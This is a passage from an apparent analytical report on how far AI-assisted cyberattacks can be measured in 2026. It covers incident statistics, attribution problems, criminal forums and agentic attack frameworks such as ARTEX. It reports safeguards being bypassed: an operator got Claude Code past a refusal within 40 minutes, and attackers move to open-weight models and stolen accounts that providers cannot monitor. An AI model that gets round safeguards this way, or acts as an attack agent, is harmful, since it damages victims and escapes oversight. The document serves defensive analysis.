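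In July, Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported figures from the security firm VulnCheck. One of its researchers concluded that, for now, AI was helping people find vulnerabilities more than it was helping them exploit them. The 1 percent figure needs to be compared with the rate for similar flaws that people found without AI, because attackers never exploit most vulnerabilities, whoever finds them. Many of the AI-discovered flaws were also recent, so attackers had had little time to use them.

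By 30 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. In early November, Martin reported from Britain that exploitation had not risen to match discovery. The two findings are consistent if exploitation was growing much more slowly than discovery.

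### Britain's national count

The NCSC's annual review is useful because its totals are comparable from year to year. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures for the 12 months to 31 August 2026, and *UK* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025) gives those for the year before.

| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
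| Incidents that needed NCSC support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

Reports rose slightly, but serious incidents fell sharply. The agency counted 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024, so the 2025 total was unusual and 2026 returned to roughly the earlier level. The fall may reflect fewer severe attacks, better defences or a change in how the agency classifies incidents. The totals show no sign of a surge in serious attacks before September 2026, even though AISI had reported large gains in AI hacking skill since April.

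The NCSC's "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks began in September, just after the review period ended, so the two statements do not conflict. The next annual review will be the first to include the rise. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, has also made a forecast, warning of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

NCSC's *7 things we learned* (2026) is based on the 337 incidents that needed support. Among large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began with attackers exploiting public-facing applications, sending phishing messages, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote services. These familiar methods suggest that attackers had little need for novel exploits, but they don't rule out AI, because an AI agent could have used any of them.

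Even one agency can publish very different incident totals. In a lecture reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne counted more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026, and attributed about three-quarters of them to states. This total is well over twice the number of nationally significant incidents, but it covers a different period, and an attack on an electricity supplier can be too minor to count as nationally significant.

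### Surveys of victims and the public

Surveys can reach victims who never disclose an attack publicly. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, ran IBM's survey of the 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. One in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", up 56 percent from the previous year, which implies an earlier share of about 16 percent. Most of these breaches involved deepfake impersonation or malware that used AI.

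AI attacks appear far more common in IBM's survey than in the *AI Hacking Incidents* ledger. If only half of the survey's 602 breaches were malicious, one in four of those would still be about 75 AI-enabled breaches, nearly as many as the 80 entries the ledger has for the entire world in 2025. Dividing those 80 entries by the 22,000 breaches in Verizon's report would put AI's share of attacks at about 0.4 percent, compared with 25 percent in IBM's survey. Neither figure is a sound estimate of the true share, because the ledger leaves out everything unpublished and counts a campaign with many victims as one entry, while IBM relied on victims to judge whether AI was involved.

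That judgement is more reliable for some attacks than for others. A company that paid money after a video call with a fake finance director will usually learn of the deception when the real director denies making the call. The same company would find it much harder to recognise AI in malware or in its own logs. The survey therefore measures AI deception better than AI-run intrusion. By contrast, the penetration testers whom Yu and colleagues surveyed were describing their own use of AI, so they at least knew whether they had used it.

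IBM's announcement also does not give the question's wording. "Did the attacker use AI?" would probably draw fewer positive answers than "Might AI have contributed to the breach?" Answers may also depend on what respondents have read in the news. In a follow-up survey in May 2026, 356 of 456 organisations had heard about highly capable models such as Mythos. If awareness makes victims more likely to suspect AI, next year's figure could rise even if attackers' use of AI does not.

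AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. AI did not necessarily cause the difference. The overall average may include accidents, which could cost less than attacks. Richer companies may also attract more elaborate attackers and be better able to pay for an investigation that detects the use of AI.

Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports that polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. This is evidence against a very large wave of attacks on individuals, but the polls could miss smaller changes. For example, if each poll had 1,000 respondents and 10 percent had experienced an incident (invented figures), the margin of error on the difference would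 be about 2.6 points. The true rate could then rise by a quarter, from 10 to 12.5 percent, without the polls reliably detecting it. The polls would also miss many attacks on companies.

### Incident responders in the autumn

The clearest sign of a general increase comes from firms that help victims after an attack. On 1 December, International Business Times' *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Are Overwhelming Security Firms, Leaving Hacking Victims Without Help* (2026) described a Reuters survey of security firms that found sharp increases in incidents and growing strain on response teams. Some firms reported unprecedented demand. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reported the same day that some firms blamed AI for the rise, though not all agreed.

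These firms can measure their own workload well, but adding up their workloads may exaggerate the number of victims. Suppose 100 companies suffer attacks in a month and each calls one response firm, for a total of 100 calls. If the firms then become so busy that half of the victims have to call three to find help, the same 100 victims make 200 calls, and demand appears to double.

This effect cannot explain why the firms first became so busy, so some real increase probably came before it. AI's share of that increase is harder to determine, especially as response firms sell help against the attacks they describe. But the timing matches the NCSC's warning and the Swiss and Indian cases, none of which depended on the Reuters survey.

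### The sources compared by date

Much of the disagreement about 2026 arises because the figures cover different periods. The British totals and the US polls, which end by September, show no general surge, while response firms reported one by the start of December. *AI Hacking Incidents* shows strong growth in published AI attacks in 2026, but not in attacks of all kinds.

| Source | Period | Does it identify AI use? | Result |
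|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | January to 17 November 2026 | Yes, with graded evidence | 177 entries, up from 80 in 2025; AI did attack work in 79 |
| AI Incident Database | To late October 2026 | Yes, but includes accidents | Entry numbers above 1,800 for AI incidents of all kinds |
| Verizon, reported by Coleman | Published May 2026 | Not in these figures | Software flaws became the most common way in (31%); ransomware in 48% of breaches, up from 44% |
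| VulnCheck, reported by Poireault | To July 2026 | Only in the discovery of flaws | Attackers had exploited 1% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities |
| Rapid7 | Autumn 2026 | Yes, in attacks it tracked | People ran most attacks; exploitation took three days on average |
| NCSC review, reported by Constantin | September 2025 to August 2026 | Not in these totals | Reports up 6%; nationally significant incidents down from 204 to 80 |
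| IBM | March 2025 to February 2026 | Yes, in victims' answers | One in four malicious breaches AI-enabled |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos, reported by Edelman | June and September 2026 | No | No detectable rise in incidents among US adults |
| Reuters, reported by International Business Times | Published 1 December 2026 | Some firms blamed AI | Sharp increases in incidents at security firms |

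## Attacks that go unseen and AI use that goes unrecognised

Published counts of AI attacks may be low because most of the attacks are never counted. An attack is counted only if someone discovers it, recognises that AI was used and publishes the finding. If each of these steps is unlikely enough, attackers could already be using AI about as widely as laboratory tests suggest.

### Attacks that nobody finds or reports

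The chance of discovery depends largely on what the attacker wants. If the criminal who broke into the freight company had copied and sold the customer database without leaving a ransom note, the company might have learned of the theft only months later, when the data turned up elsewhere. If the criminal had broken in just to sell the access, the company might have had nothing to notice until the buyer used it.

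Late discovery also misleads investigators about who uses AI. Suppose attackers begin 100 AI-run ransomware attacks and 100 AI-run espionage operations every month from September, and that victims notice ransomware at once but take nine months to notice espionage. By early December, attackers have begun 300 of each. Investigators know of all 300 ransomware attacks and none of the espionage operations, and might conclude that only criminals use AI. Publication adds a further delay, which was about two months for GTG-1002.

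Many victims who discover a crime never report it. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on the sources of evidence about AI hacking, cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15 percent of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. That finding presumably doesn't account for crimes the victims never noticed.

The 15 percent figure gives a sense of scale, but it would be a mistake to use it as the chance of publication in the chain. Police do not publish every case they receive, and a security firm may publish a case that the victim never took to the police. Cybercrime also includes fraud against individuals, who may report at a different rate from companies. If the 177 attacks that *AI Hacking Incidents* lists for 2026 were nonetheless 15 percent of the true number, the true number would be 1,180. That is still small compared with what IBM's finding that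 one in four malicious breaches involved AI would imply. If IBM's respondents are even roughly right, a much larger loss must occur elsewhere in the chain.

A low reporting rate hides growth in attacks only if the rate is also falling. If victims report 15 percent of attacks every year and the attacks double, the reports double too.

### What the provider and the victim each see

Even a discovered attack may not look like an AI attack, because the evidence is split between two organisations. The model's provider can read the attacker's instructions but may not know whether the network's owner agreed to a test. GTG-1002 took advantage of this by posing as a security company. The victim knows it did not agree to a test, but it sees only logins and commands, not the attacker's instructions to the model.

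Some companies have tried to combine the two views. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how the company gave OpenAI information about servers and other infrastructure that known attackers used, so that OpenAI could look for misuse of its service. This works well for attackers that somebody is already tracking, but much less well for newcomers. Google can make the same comparison internally.

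How much a provider sees depends on how the attacker gets access to the model.

| How the attacker gets access | What the model's provider can see |
|---|---|
| An account in the attacker's own or an invented name | The whole session |
| A stolen account | The whole session, under an innocent customer's name |
| An illegal reseller | Sessions from many buyers, possibly mixed together in a few accounts |
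| Accounts with several providers | One part of the attack each |
| An open-weight model on the attacker's own machines | Nothing |

*AI Hacking Incidents* has entries from May 2024 onwards for this kind of theft, called "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a customer's access to a language model. A provider that investigates a hijacked account will first find the customer, who may not know that anything is wrong. When a reseller sells access, the provider may struggle to tell which requests belong to the same attack, and banning the account does not identify the buyer.

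Open-weight models can lower the chance that an attack is discovered, as well as the chance that anyone recognises the use of AI. The target's logs look the same whichever model the attacker uses, but a provider that catches an attack can warn the target. Anthropic notified GTG-1002's victims. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider could have warned the victims, and some might never have found out.

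Attackers had already moved in this direction by late 2026. In November, the FBI and Britain's NCSC warned about the agentic framework ARTEX. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) quotes the FBI's finding that attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX most commonly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The Flash models were cheap and showed no visible safeguards when attackers presented their work as penetration testing. An American provider's logs would contain nothing about an attack that used only these Chinese models.

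An attacker can also rent an open-weight model from its developer or a hosting company, and either may keep logs. But those companies may not look for misuse, and foreign investigators may have no way to obtain the logs.

### Whether this evidence will last

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that the already limited evidence about attackers' use of AI may shrink. Provider logs are the clearest source of this evidence. According to the essay, attackers would probably leave the services that produce these logs if open-weight models became about as cost-effective as the providers' models, if safeguards became too strict for an attack to succeed, or if most attacks didn't need the best models. Strict safeguards, like those on Claude Fable 5, make a model harder to misuse, but the provider can no longer observe the attackers who leave because of them.

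Public hacking tools and criminal forums also give an incomplete picture of how attackers work. Defenders can study the tools, but the maker of HexStrike-AI withheld parts of it for fear of helping criminals. Researchers who studied forum conversations from January to July 2025 found that criminals were generally sceptical about AI's usefulness for attacks, but this may no longer be true. The most skilled attackers seldom discuss their methods on forums, and others may move to private channels.

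The essay also predicts that forensic evidence will weaken as models get better at hiding what they do. This is plausible, but the laboratory evidence is mixed. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but almost the same at evasion.

Attackers' own servers became a larger source of evidence during 2026, and the argument may give them too little weight. An agentic framework may leave instructions, plans and results in files on the machine that runs it. Google found exploit_agent on such a server, and the FBI's findings about ARTEX also came from copies that attackers were running. The essay itself gives two more examples. Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and recovered the standing instructions and permissions that the attacker had given Claude Code. Check Point Research watched the infrastructure of someone developing malware called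 VoidLink and used the internal documents and code there to reconstruct how the developer had used AI. This evidence does not depend on the provider, so investigators can still collect it if attackers move to open-weight models. However, it does depend on attackers making mistakes, so it may reveal little about careful attackers.

### How investigators recognise AI

Recovered prompts are the best evidence that an attacker used AI, and they often show what the attacker wanted it to do. The prompts may not show whether the AI succeeded, since an attacker can ask for a working exploit and get a broken one.

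Malware that calls a language model, such as LAMEHUG, is also strong evidence that an attacker used AI. But investigators can find this evidence only when the malware itself makes the call. In most agentic frameworks, the model runs on the attacker's server and sends commands to the victim's machines, so the files on those machines may contain no reference to AI.

Traces of a known framework are also useful, since investigators can compare them with a copy of the software. They show which tool the attacker had, but not who or what was making the decisions, because some frameworks have ordinary remote-control functions that a person can operate by hand.

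Code style is much weaker evidence. According to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*, Microsoft noticed emoji markers and conversational comments in code from a group it calls Coral Sleet, and considered these traits consistent with help from AI. But some programmers write like that themselves, and others copy from public software that somebody else wrote with AI, so AI may have written the code even if the attacker never used it.

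To judge such a sign, one needs to know how often it is wrong, and threat reports generally do not give an error rate. The omission matters more than it might seem. Let s be the true share of malware that attackers wrote with AI, d the share of that malware that the style test detects, and e the share of human-written malware that it flags by mistake. The share that the test flags is then:

f = s × d + (1 − s) × e

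Rearranging this gives the true share:

s = (f − e) / (d − e)

Suppose the test flags 20 percent of all samples and detects 60 percent of those written with AI (invented figures). The true share of samples written with AI then depends heavily on the test's false-alarm rate.

| False alarms among human-written samples | True share written with AI | Share of flagged samples that are really AI-written |
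|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31% | 93% |
| 10% | 20% | 60% |
| 18% | 5% | 14% |

An analyst who sees only the 20 percent cannot tell these cases apart. In the first, the count is too low because the test misses many AI-written samples. In the last, the count is about four times too high because people wrote most of the flagged samples without AI. Relying on this kind of evidence can therefore lead analysts to count AI attacks that never happened, as well as to miss real ones.

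Investigators also look at speed. Commands that arrive too fast for a person to type suggest automation, but hackers have used scripts without AI for decades. It is better evidence of AI if each new command responds sensibly to the last error, because a simple script that fails tends to repeat itself or stop. This still doesn't prove AI was used, since a skilled person can adapt quickly, a team can work in parallel, and a good programmer can anticipate some errors.

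Some uses of AI leave nothing for an intrusion investigator to find. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes a group, Jasper Sleet, that uses AI to get hired by its targets, keep the job and misuse the access that comes with it. The employer's logs show an employee logging in, and the AI's contribution may be in a job application that the security department never reads.

Even when investigators are confident that AI was involved, they often cannot identify the model. *AI Hacking Incidents* names the model in only 119 of its 289 entries (41 percent). Without the model's name, investigators do not know which provider to ask for the missing evidence.

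### The intrusion at an internet provider

A case that Microsoft published on 1 December 2026 shows how these clues fit together. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes an attack on the servers of an unnamed internet service provider. The case is particularly useful because the activity took place inside the network, where published evidence of AI use is scarce.

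The attacker ran commands through a web application on one of the provider's servers and found what they needed to open a database. About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, they were querying subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers. Within 13 minutes, they had placed web shells, small programs that accept commands through a web page, on three neighbouring servers. When those servers could not connect directly to the outside, the attacker turned one machine into a relay for the others. The attack lasted a few hours before the intruder was contained.

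None of this proves that AI was involved. The link to AI came from the address that the compromised servers were contacting. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) explains that a web page at that address was the control panel for CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform for penetration testing. This is strong evidence that the attacker was running the platform. But CyberStrikeAI also manages web shells and remote connections, and a person could use those functions without asking the AI to plan anything. Microsoft said that the link "doesn't show how each action was performed" or how the operator and the AI divided the work.

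The pattern of commands adds some evidence about the AI's role. In one example from Decipher, after a probe of a database service failed, the next attempt changed a position in the data packet from 26 to 28 bytes and the waiting time from six to eight seconds. Data collection, movement to other servers and work on the relay also overlapped. An expert could have made any one of these adjustments, but AI likely did some of the work, because there were many adjustments in quick succession, on several tasks at once, and from a server with an AI attack platform. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft concluded that AI had sped up the cycle of trying, failing and adjusting, but that the evidence did not establish full autonomy.

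Microsoft pointed out that the timings cover only the activity it observed, not any preparation. If the attacker had spent two weeks studying the web application beforehand, the seven minutes would still be correct but would cover only the last and quickest part of the work. Microsoft also did not name a software flaw that let the attacker in, so the case provides little evidence about whether AI could have managed the break-in.

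Microsoft found similar habits in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator and a retailer. The intrusions shared a way of labelling tasks, a style of command and quick adjustments after failures. Geller (2026), in *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*, called them "likely AI-enabled". The evidence is weaker than in the first case, because Microsoft could not connect the seven to a CyberStrikeAI control panel. Microsoft did not claim that they were one campaign or had one operator. This report might therefore add one AI attack to a database if direct evidence is required for inclusion, or eight if resemblance is enough.

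The attacker later replaced the control panel with a modified version of ARTEX called Hounded. A researcher who examined the server a month later would have linked it to a different tool. Microsoft warned that the replacement did not, by itself, tie this attacker to anyone else using ARTEX.

### Whether AI made the difference

Even if investigators could always tell when an attacker had used AI, they would not know whether the attack would have happened without it. The internet provider's attacker used largely familiar techniques, and a competent person could probably have stolen the same records without AI, but more slowly.

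Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) similarly reports that several attacker groups the company tracks, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, used ARTEX to "accelerate their existing workflows" in scanning networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. Groups like these had targets and methods before they started using the tool.

The number of attacks that use AI can be larger than the number that happen because of it. If a gang that breaks into 10 companies a month starts using AI in every attack and breaks into 15, an accurate count would record 15 AI attacks, but AI would be responsible for only five additional victims. If the gang instead used AI to save labour and still broke into 10 companies, the count of AI attacks would rise from zero to 10 while the number of victims stayed the same. AI may still make each attack more damaging, because faster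 attacks leave defenders less time to react.

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues treats this as a central gap in the evidence, concluding that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. It judges AI's contribution to the rise in data and credential theft between 2024 and 2025 to be limited and probably secondary to other causes. It adds that some attackers would have been unlikely to launch their attacks without AI. These findings are compatible, because AI may help a novice enormously while barely changing the total number of attacks. The judgement predates the spread of agentic frameworks in the autumn of 2026, so it may not hold for that period.

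### Who gains from publishing

An investigator who recognises that an attack used AI still has to decide whether to tell anyone. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes that providers share what they find when it is in their interest. The people involved do not all have the same interests.

Victims usually have good reasons to keep an attack quiet, such as embarrassment, lawsuits and the loss of customers. If the attack becomes public anyway, they may have an incentive to exaggerate the role of AI, because blaming advanced AI may be more comfortable than blaming a password that nobody had changed.

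A report of misuse is bad publicity for a model provider because it shows that the safeguards failed, but it can also promote the company by showing that it monitors for misuse and that its model is powerful. Observers had this promotional motive in mind in the spring of 2026, when they argued about Anthropic's account of the vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. A commercial motive affects which cases the public hears about, though it does not make a report false.

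Security firms also have reasons both to publicise attacks and to keep quiet about them. Reports of a frightening new kind of attack help them sell protection. But their clients expect confidentiality, and a firm that is secretly monitoring an attacker's server will lose that access if it publishes too soon.

Governments know more about attacks than they publish. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* draws partly on classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. An agency may stay silent to protect a source, or to avoid revealing to a hostile state that it has noticed an operation. It may also publish to embarrass that state or to frighten companies into installing patches. These decisions probably affect public reporting on espionage more than on other kinds of attack.

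Published cases undercount the use of AI in attacks, and they probably overrepresent attacks in which AI did something new. As more criminals use chatbots to polish their emails, publishers have less reason to mention it, which could skew the apparent mix of attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* has 79 entries for 2026 in which AI did some of the attack work and 98 in which it assisted a person. If publishers were four times as likely to write up the first kind (an invented ratio), publishing both kinds at that higher rate would give 392 assisted cases instead of 98, and the share in which AI did attack work would fall from 45 percent to 17 percent.

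### What hidden attacks should leave behind

Together, these problems could easily hide most AI-assisted attacks. An investigator can miss a chatbot's part in a convincing email even if nobody tries to conceal it. This alone might explain much of the difference between the ledger's 80 entries for 2025 and the share of AI-enabled breaches in IBM's survey.

Unseen attacks and unrecognised AI use explain less well why the expected damage is missing from the data. A company will notice that its servers have been scrambled even if nobody recognises that AI was involved, and the attack can still appear in general statistics on breaches, ransomware and serious incidents. If AI had caused many more such attacks, those statistics should have risen. In Britain, nationally significant incidents fell from 204 to 80 in the year to August 2026, and polls of US adults up to September found no detectable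 increase in cyber incidents.

These figures can rule out only a large effect. Chance could move a count of 80 by about 17 in either direction, and the British total had already swung from 89 to 204 and back. A few dozen serious attacks that would not have happened without AI could go unnoticed among changes of that size. The totals also would not change if attackers had replaced their old methods with AI without attacking anyone new. They are also of little use for measuring espionage, which is missing from general statistics for the same reason it is missing from AI counts.

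The autumn of 2026 was a harder test of this explanation. Agencies reported more attacks with agentic frameworks, and incident-response firms were so busy that some turned clients away. Better recognition may explain part of the increase in reports, because investigators find more cases of ARTEX once they know what it looks like. It cannot explain the demand for incident response, since victims call for help without knowing which tool the attacker used. The increase in AI-run attacks seems to have become visible within weeks, which would be surprising if such attacks usually went unseen.

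The British agency's own observations support this. The NCSC described the current frameworks as noisy, and therefore easy to detect, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the November post behind its warning. Martin reports that the agency cautioned this may change if future frameworks put more weight on stealth. This evidence is somewhat circular, because the agency can only describe attacks that somebody noticed. Noisy attacks are also easy to detect only if somebody is looking, and a freight company with 300 staff may have nobody to read its logs.

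A mass campaign is likely to be reported even if few of its victims would notice it. Suppose each organisation that an agent attacks has an independent 5 percent chance of noticing and telling the authorities. If the agent attacks 100 organisations, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. With 1,000 targets, the chance is practically zero. If the attacker chooses only five targets, it is 77 percent, even with a tool as easy to detect as the current ones.

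## How quickly attackers take up AI

Even if investigators noticed every attack and recognised every use of AI, they would find few AI attacks if most attackers had not started using it. Laboratories test new models because they are new, but criminals need a reason beyond novelty to try one. The delay between laboratory testing and criminal use depends largely on money and habit. The spread of AI attack tools in the autumn of 2026 gave the first good chance to measure that delay.

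### Why attackers might wait

Many attackers already make money without AI, so they can have good reason to ignore an effective AI tool if the gain is small or the tool might soon stop working. Suppose a gang earns $50,000 a month from leaked passwords and rented malware (all figures here are invented). If it stops for a month to learn to attack with AI, it loses $50,000. If AI then raises its income by 20 percent, it gains $10,000 a month and needs five months to recover the loss. If the AI provider closed its account after three months, the gang would end up poorer.

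Criminal groups also depend on suppliers. Some groups break into networks and sell the access, others rent out infected machines, and most attackers rely on code that somebody else wrote. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) compares criminal groups to small start-ups with no outside investors and no protection from predatory competitors, which leaves them little money for experiments. AI may reach many attackers only when a supplier builds it into something they can buy or download.

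Attackers must also check AI output for errors. According to CSIS, two ransomware families, FunkLocker and RALord, share encryption flaws that come from templates produced by WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. If flawed encryption lets victims recover their files, they have less reason to pay.

The strongest models are also hard to get. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Models on general sale may refuse to help, although refusals do not always delay an attacker for long. CSIS describes a single operator who broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 with Claude Code and ChatGPT. Claude Code at first refused to do reconnaissance, but the operator had it working on the live attack 40 minutes later.

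Restrictions on one model also matter less once other models catch up. In *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, July 2026), two Georgetown University researchers argued that limiting access could only be a temporary solution. They pointed to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Early research suggested that it might match the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity, and Z.ai could not stop anyone from downloading it.

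### What members of criminal forums say and buy

Hughes and colleagues searched for AI-related terms in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely.

Members were very interested in "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no restrictions. But most were asking for free access or speculating about the future, and the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used these products to learn hacking or build working tools. The apparent developers of one product admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

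From early 2024, members talked less about Dark AI and more about ways around the restrictions on mainstream models. Getting around them became harder late that year, and members complained that a working method usually lasted between a few days and a week. That is too short for the invented gang's five-month payback. Some members turned to open-weight models, whose restrictions don't change after download, but found them slower and much less useful.

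AI saved time for people who could already program, mostly on ordinary software. Beginners got little from it because they could not tell which part of the code was wrong, so they kept using ready-made scripts. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new vulnerability, and no market for AI agents that would run a criminal's servers or networks of infected machines.

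AI caught on mainly in trades that earn very little per attempt, such as social media bots, some romance scams, and ad-funded websites full of filler text. People in these trades had automated much of their work before chatbots existed, so AI fitted their routines.

The researchers later added data up to 10 July 2026. From January, many forum members began using Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers were doing, but again mainly for general programming. Many people announced that they had finished an AI-built project, then complained that they could not make money from it. Members who discussed agents mostly used them for dull administrative work and running bots.

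The study leaves out state agencies and organised gangs, and the forums reveal little about them. Skilled members may also keep a profitable method to themselves. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but argue that real gains would have left far more evidence, because anyone who could demonstrate a repeatable method would win status and customers. Their argument is fairly convincing, since members did share such methods for spam and scams.

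The researchers also consider laboratory experiments a poor guide to what criminals will do. Their example is Rowhammer, which corrupts data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Experts can do this in a laboratory, but criminals have largely not adopted it. The comparison applies to AI only while AI attacks remain hard to set up. If somebody packages the difficult parts in a free download, AI becomes another of the ready-made tools that forum members already prefer.

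### Attackers in the middle

The forum evidence partly supports CrowdStrike's view, which CSIS shares, that moderately resourced attackers gain most from AI. The Mexican case also fits this view, because the operator knew enough to direct every stage of the attack, but one person could not have searched hundreds of servers by hand in the same time. However, CrowdStrike's view is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, and the forum evidence can test only the part about beginners, not whether mid-level attackers gain more than elite ones.

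After studying 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separated high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. Orchestration here means getting AI systems to carry out a sequence of steps and act on the results. If Anthropic is right, free software that does the orchestration could increase attacks more than a slightly better model would.

### What an agentic offensive framework contains

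An agentic offensive framework is a larger version of the scaffold that testers use. It usually also records what its security tools find and gives the operator a control panel for entering goals. Several agents can work at once. One might map a company's websites while another tests passwords, and each can use what the other has found.

AI hacking frameworks usually run on models from other developers. ARTEX, the most widely used framework of autumn 2026, can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and several other model families. If one provider closes an operator's account, the operator can switch to another provider. The framework also becomes more capable whenever a better model comes out.

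The security tools inside the frameworks are not new either. According to Martin, the NCSC judged that they gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agency said the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn instantly from failures and cost little to run at scale. A human attacker might try the three most promising of a company's 200 web addresses, while an agent can try all 200 and find one that the company has forgotten.

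### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks. It identified ARTEX as the predominant framework and also named CAIRN, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. It attributed the rise largely to the wide availability of such frameworks, along with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial models. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the incidents involved automated attempts on many of an organisation's internet-facing services in quick succession.

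An earlier NCSC assessment had forecast that by 2027, AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. The finding that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses fits that forecast. But the agency did not publish a count with its warning, so the size of the "marked rise" is unknown.

#### ARTEX

A developer released ARTEX for free on the software site GitHub in the summer of 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing. The FBI dates the release to July, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August. In its alert of 13 November, the FBI dates the first malicious campaigns to August at the latest, so attackers took up the tool within weeks of its release. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces most of the alert.

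In South Korea, attackers using ARTEX stole roughly 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions. An attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service led to sign-in attempts, which are not break-ins, at more than 2,250 other customer environments. The FBI also reported that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Like the fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy range, these were the quickest cases and may be far from typical.

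The FBI warned that ARTEX let people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. RAND's retest, in which agents solved every challenge from its novice trial, makes this plausible. But the users investigators have named include established state-linked groups such as Salt Typhoon. The published cases are therefore better evidence of what ARTEX does for experienced attackers than of how many beginners have started attacking.

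Some attackers also avoid paying for AI. Greig reports that Amazon observed groups with links to China using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models. The groups used the stolen access to run the agents that searched for more credentials. A group that does this has little to lose by experimenting, because its victims pay for the computing.

#### The European Commission

The European Commission detected an attack on its systems on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four days later, according to *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (Xinhua, 2026). It took several applications offline. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*).

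The Commission said that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but declined to name it. Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified the tool as ARTEX. By 19 November, investigators had found no breach affecting Commission staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand, but they had not finished their work or assessed the attack's scale. Some of the disruption came from the Commission's own precautions, so the ten days are a better measure of the attack's effect on the Commission than of what the AI achieved.

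The public learned of the attack four weeks after the Commission detected it, and only because journalists asked. A spokesperson explained that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. A less prominent victim might never have disclosed the attack.

#### The CAIRN campaign

On 19 October, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used CAIRN's agents to break into more than 100 company websites. The attacks reportedly cost about $50 each in tokens, or about $5,000 for 100 successful attacks. Failed attempts would have added to this, but a small criminal group could afford even several times as much.

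An attacker who breaks into a website can gain much less than the criminal in the freight company example, who moved through the whole network. Still, the campaign is good evidence that one attacker with AI agents can reach many victims, though *AI Hacking Incidents* would list it as only one entry.

### What a count of consoles shows

Operators control ARTEX through a web page, or console, which many of them leave open to the internet. Every version displays the same small browser icon, which makes the consoles easy to find. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 consoles in internet scans between 1 June and 24 November.

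The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse. About 90 percent of the consoles (7,596) first appeared after that date. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the removal. An English translation appeared on the day of the removal, and other people had kept copies of the original.

Copies kept spreading after the original was removed, but the removal did not necessarily cause the growth. News of the attacks was spreading at the same time, which gave both criminals and defenders a reason to install a copy. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's alert, people made a new copy of the English version about every two minutes. Many of them may have been security staff who wanted to understand the threat.

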